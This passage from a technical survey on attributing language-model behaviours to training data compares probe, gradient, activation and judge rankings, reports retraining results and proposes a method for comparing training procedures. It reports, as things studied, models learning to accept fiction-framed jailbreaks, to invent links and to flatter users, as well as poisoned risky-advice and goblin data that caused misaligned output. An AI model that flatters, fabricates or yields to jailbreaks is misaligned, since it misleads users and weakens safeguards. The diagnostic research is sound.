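| Remove all pairs with responses from four source models | 84% |

Steering can't provide this kind of evidence. Removing 30,000 pairs chosen by the probe also worked better than removing as many chosen by a gradient-based method or by a language model acting as a judge, although both of these did better than the probe at the smallest number tested. Scoring the dataset took about 12 GPU-hours with the probe and 128 with gradients.

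The last row is not directly comparable with the others. Twenty models wrote the responses, and if they all contributed equally, excluding four would remove about 37% of the pairs, compared with 8% in the first row. None of these experiments tested the clusters, because the ranking came from prompts chosen to show a known behaviour. A test of the clusters would remove the training pairs in one cluster.

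*Concept Influence* (2026) shows that ranking data with simple probes is a first-order approximation of an influence formula, which gives a theoretical reason why probes might work. It also reports that this ranking runs more than 20 times faster than gradient-based methods, with competitive results.

Other retraining experiments were much less successful. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 documents and studied seven behaviours, including bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the documents with gradients, activations, probes and a language-model judge, removed the top 10% or 25%, and fine-tuned again. For most behaviours, with the clear exception of refusing harmful requests, this worked no better than removing random documents.

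They also removed every bold marker from the training data, and the model still used bold text just as often. Fine-tuning only on coding problems still produced many of the behaviours. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned them before fine-tuning, as part of a general assistant persona, and that almost any assistant-like data brings them out. If so, no group of fine-tuning documents is responsible for them. Similarly, the bulleted-list atom in Gemma might have a direction that strongly controls lists but documents that hardly affect them.

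The ranking methods did work in a control with a known cause. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless documents, and training on this mixture made the model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. They then used each method to choose 6,000 documents to remove.

| Ranking method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
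| None | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| Gradients (EKFAC) | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97% | 0% |

Gradients found slightly more of the risky examples than activations did, but removing the examples they found helped less. Either the two methods found examples of different importance, or variation between training runs explains the gap. In both cases, measuring how much removal helps requires retraining the model, because counting the suspicious documents a method finds isn't enough.

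Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, also from 2026, is closer to the original purpose of datamodels because it predicts the effect of training. It describes preference data using concepts found inside the model, and its predictions of what DPO would strengthen or weaken matched what the model learned with an R² of 0.9. But a datamodel predicts how the result changes when the training set changes, which is harder than predicting the result of training on one dataset.

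Among about 260,000 preference pairs, the method found clusters that taught the model to accept jailbreaks framed as fiction, to invent links, and to flatter users who asked nonsensical physics questions. To test the method, Goodfire added mentions of goblins to some responses. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers, and the method found the cause and removed the effect. It only partly fixed the invented links and the flattery. Independent tests would be useful because Goodfire sells a product based on the method.

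### Groups may change with the attribution method

A November 2026 comparison by Schoenegger and Roth shows how much the choice of method matters. They applied 12 methods to 35 fine-tuned models (seven base models, each trained separately on five datasets), using 1,000 documents per model. Four of the methods used gradients, three used the model's internal states, two used separate embedding models, and three used overlap between words.

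One test measured how often one method's scores correctly predicted which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same kind. It exceeded 65% across kinds only between word overlap and embedding models. Schoenegger and Roth call agreement across kinds task-dependent in the abstract, but in their detailed results they describe it as largely the same for every task. Agreement within a kind varied more between tasks.

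Clustering depends more on the similarities among documents than on their ranking for one target. Schoenegger and Roth used CKA to compare these similarities between methods, and agreement was again high within most kinds of method and low across kinds. Gradients with and without a curvature correction gave similar structure, though their rankings hardly correlated. Finding the same group with two gradient methods therefore only weakly confirms it.

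The examples suggest why the differences arise. Word overlap often matched documents that shared a prompt template. Gradients, internal states and embedding models sometimes placed refusals next to statements about the model's knowledge cutoff, although the topics were unrelated.

A group found with gradients may therefore not appear with activations, so it makes sense to try one method of each kind and compare the groupings with the adjusted Rand index. We can't tell from disagreement alone which method is wrong, and agreement could come from something trivial, such as document length. Schoenegger and Roth did no retraining, so they measured agreement but not correctness. To confirm a group, we can use the retraining test described earlier for images, with control documents that match the group's task type and length.

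### Comparing two ways to train a language model

No published study seems to have used gradients or activations to compare two full language-model training procedures as ModelDiff did for image classifiers. The closest example is Chamdal's use of ModelDiff on three fine-tuning methods. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* also compared influence rankings between language models, but only by how much they overlapped. Xiao and Aranguri compared a model before and after one stage of training, rather than two procedures that use the same data. Rosser lists comparison across models as future work.

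Such a study would first have to convert each model's gradients into attributions, with one coordinate per training document, and could then compute residuals as in ModelDiff. It could not subtract one model's gradient atoms directly from the other's, because an atom's coordinates correspond to model parameters, which have no shared meaning across separately trained models and may differ in number.

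The two models would also write different responses to the same prompt, so we would have to score fixed texts. For example, we could write one response with bullet points and one without, and explain the difference between their log-probabilities under each model. Repeating the training with several seeds would show how much the attributions differ between runs of the same procedure.

The study would also need access to the whole training process. According to Ai2, which develops OLMo, open data, code and intermediate checkpoints let Goodfire change one part of the process and compare the result with the official models. With only the final weights, we could run a crosscoder but could not trace a difference to training documents.

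To confirm a difference, we would remove the same group of documents R from both procedures. If B₁ and B₂ are the rates of the behaviour under the two procedures and S is the full training set, the quantity to measure is

[B₁(S) − B₁(S without R)] − [B₂(S) − B₂(S without R)].

Suppose removing R lowers the rate from 40% to 15% under the first procedure and from 40% to 35% under the second. The drops are 25 and 5 points, a difference of 20. If removing the same number of random documents lowers the rates by 5 and 3 points, 2 of those 20 points are not due to which documents were removed. With five seeds, testing one group takes 30 training runs, five for each of the two procedures on each of three datasets: the full data, the data without R, and the data without the random documents. That is practical for fine-tuning on a small dataset, but not for pre-training a large model.
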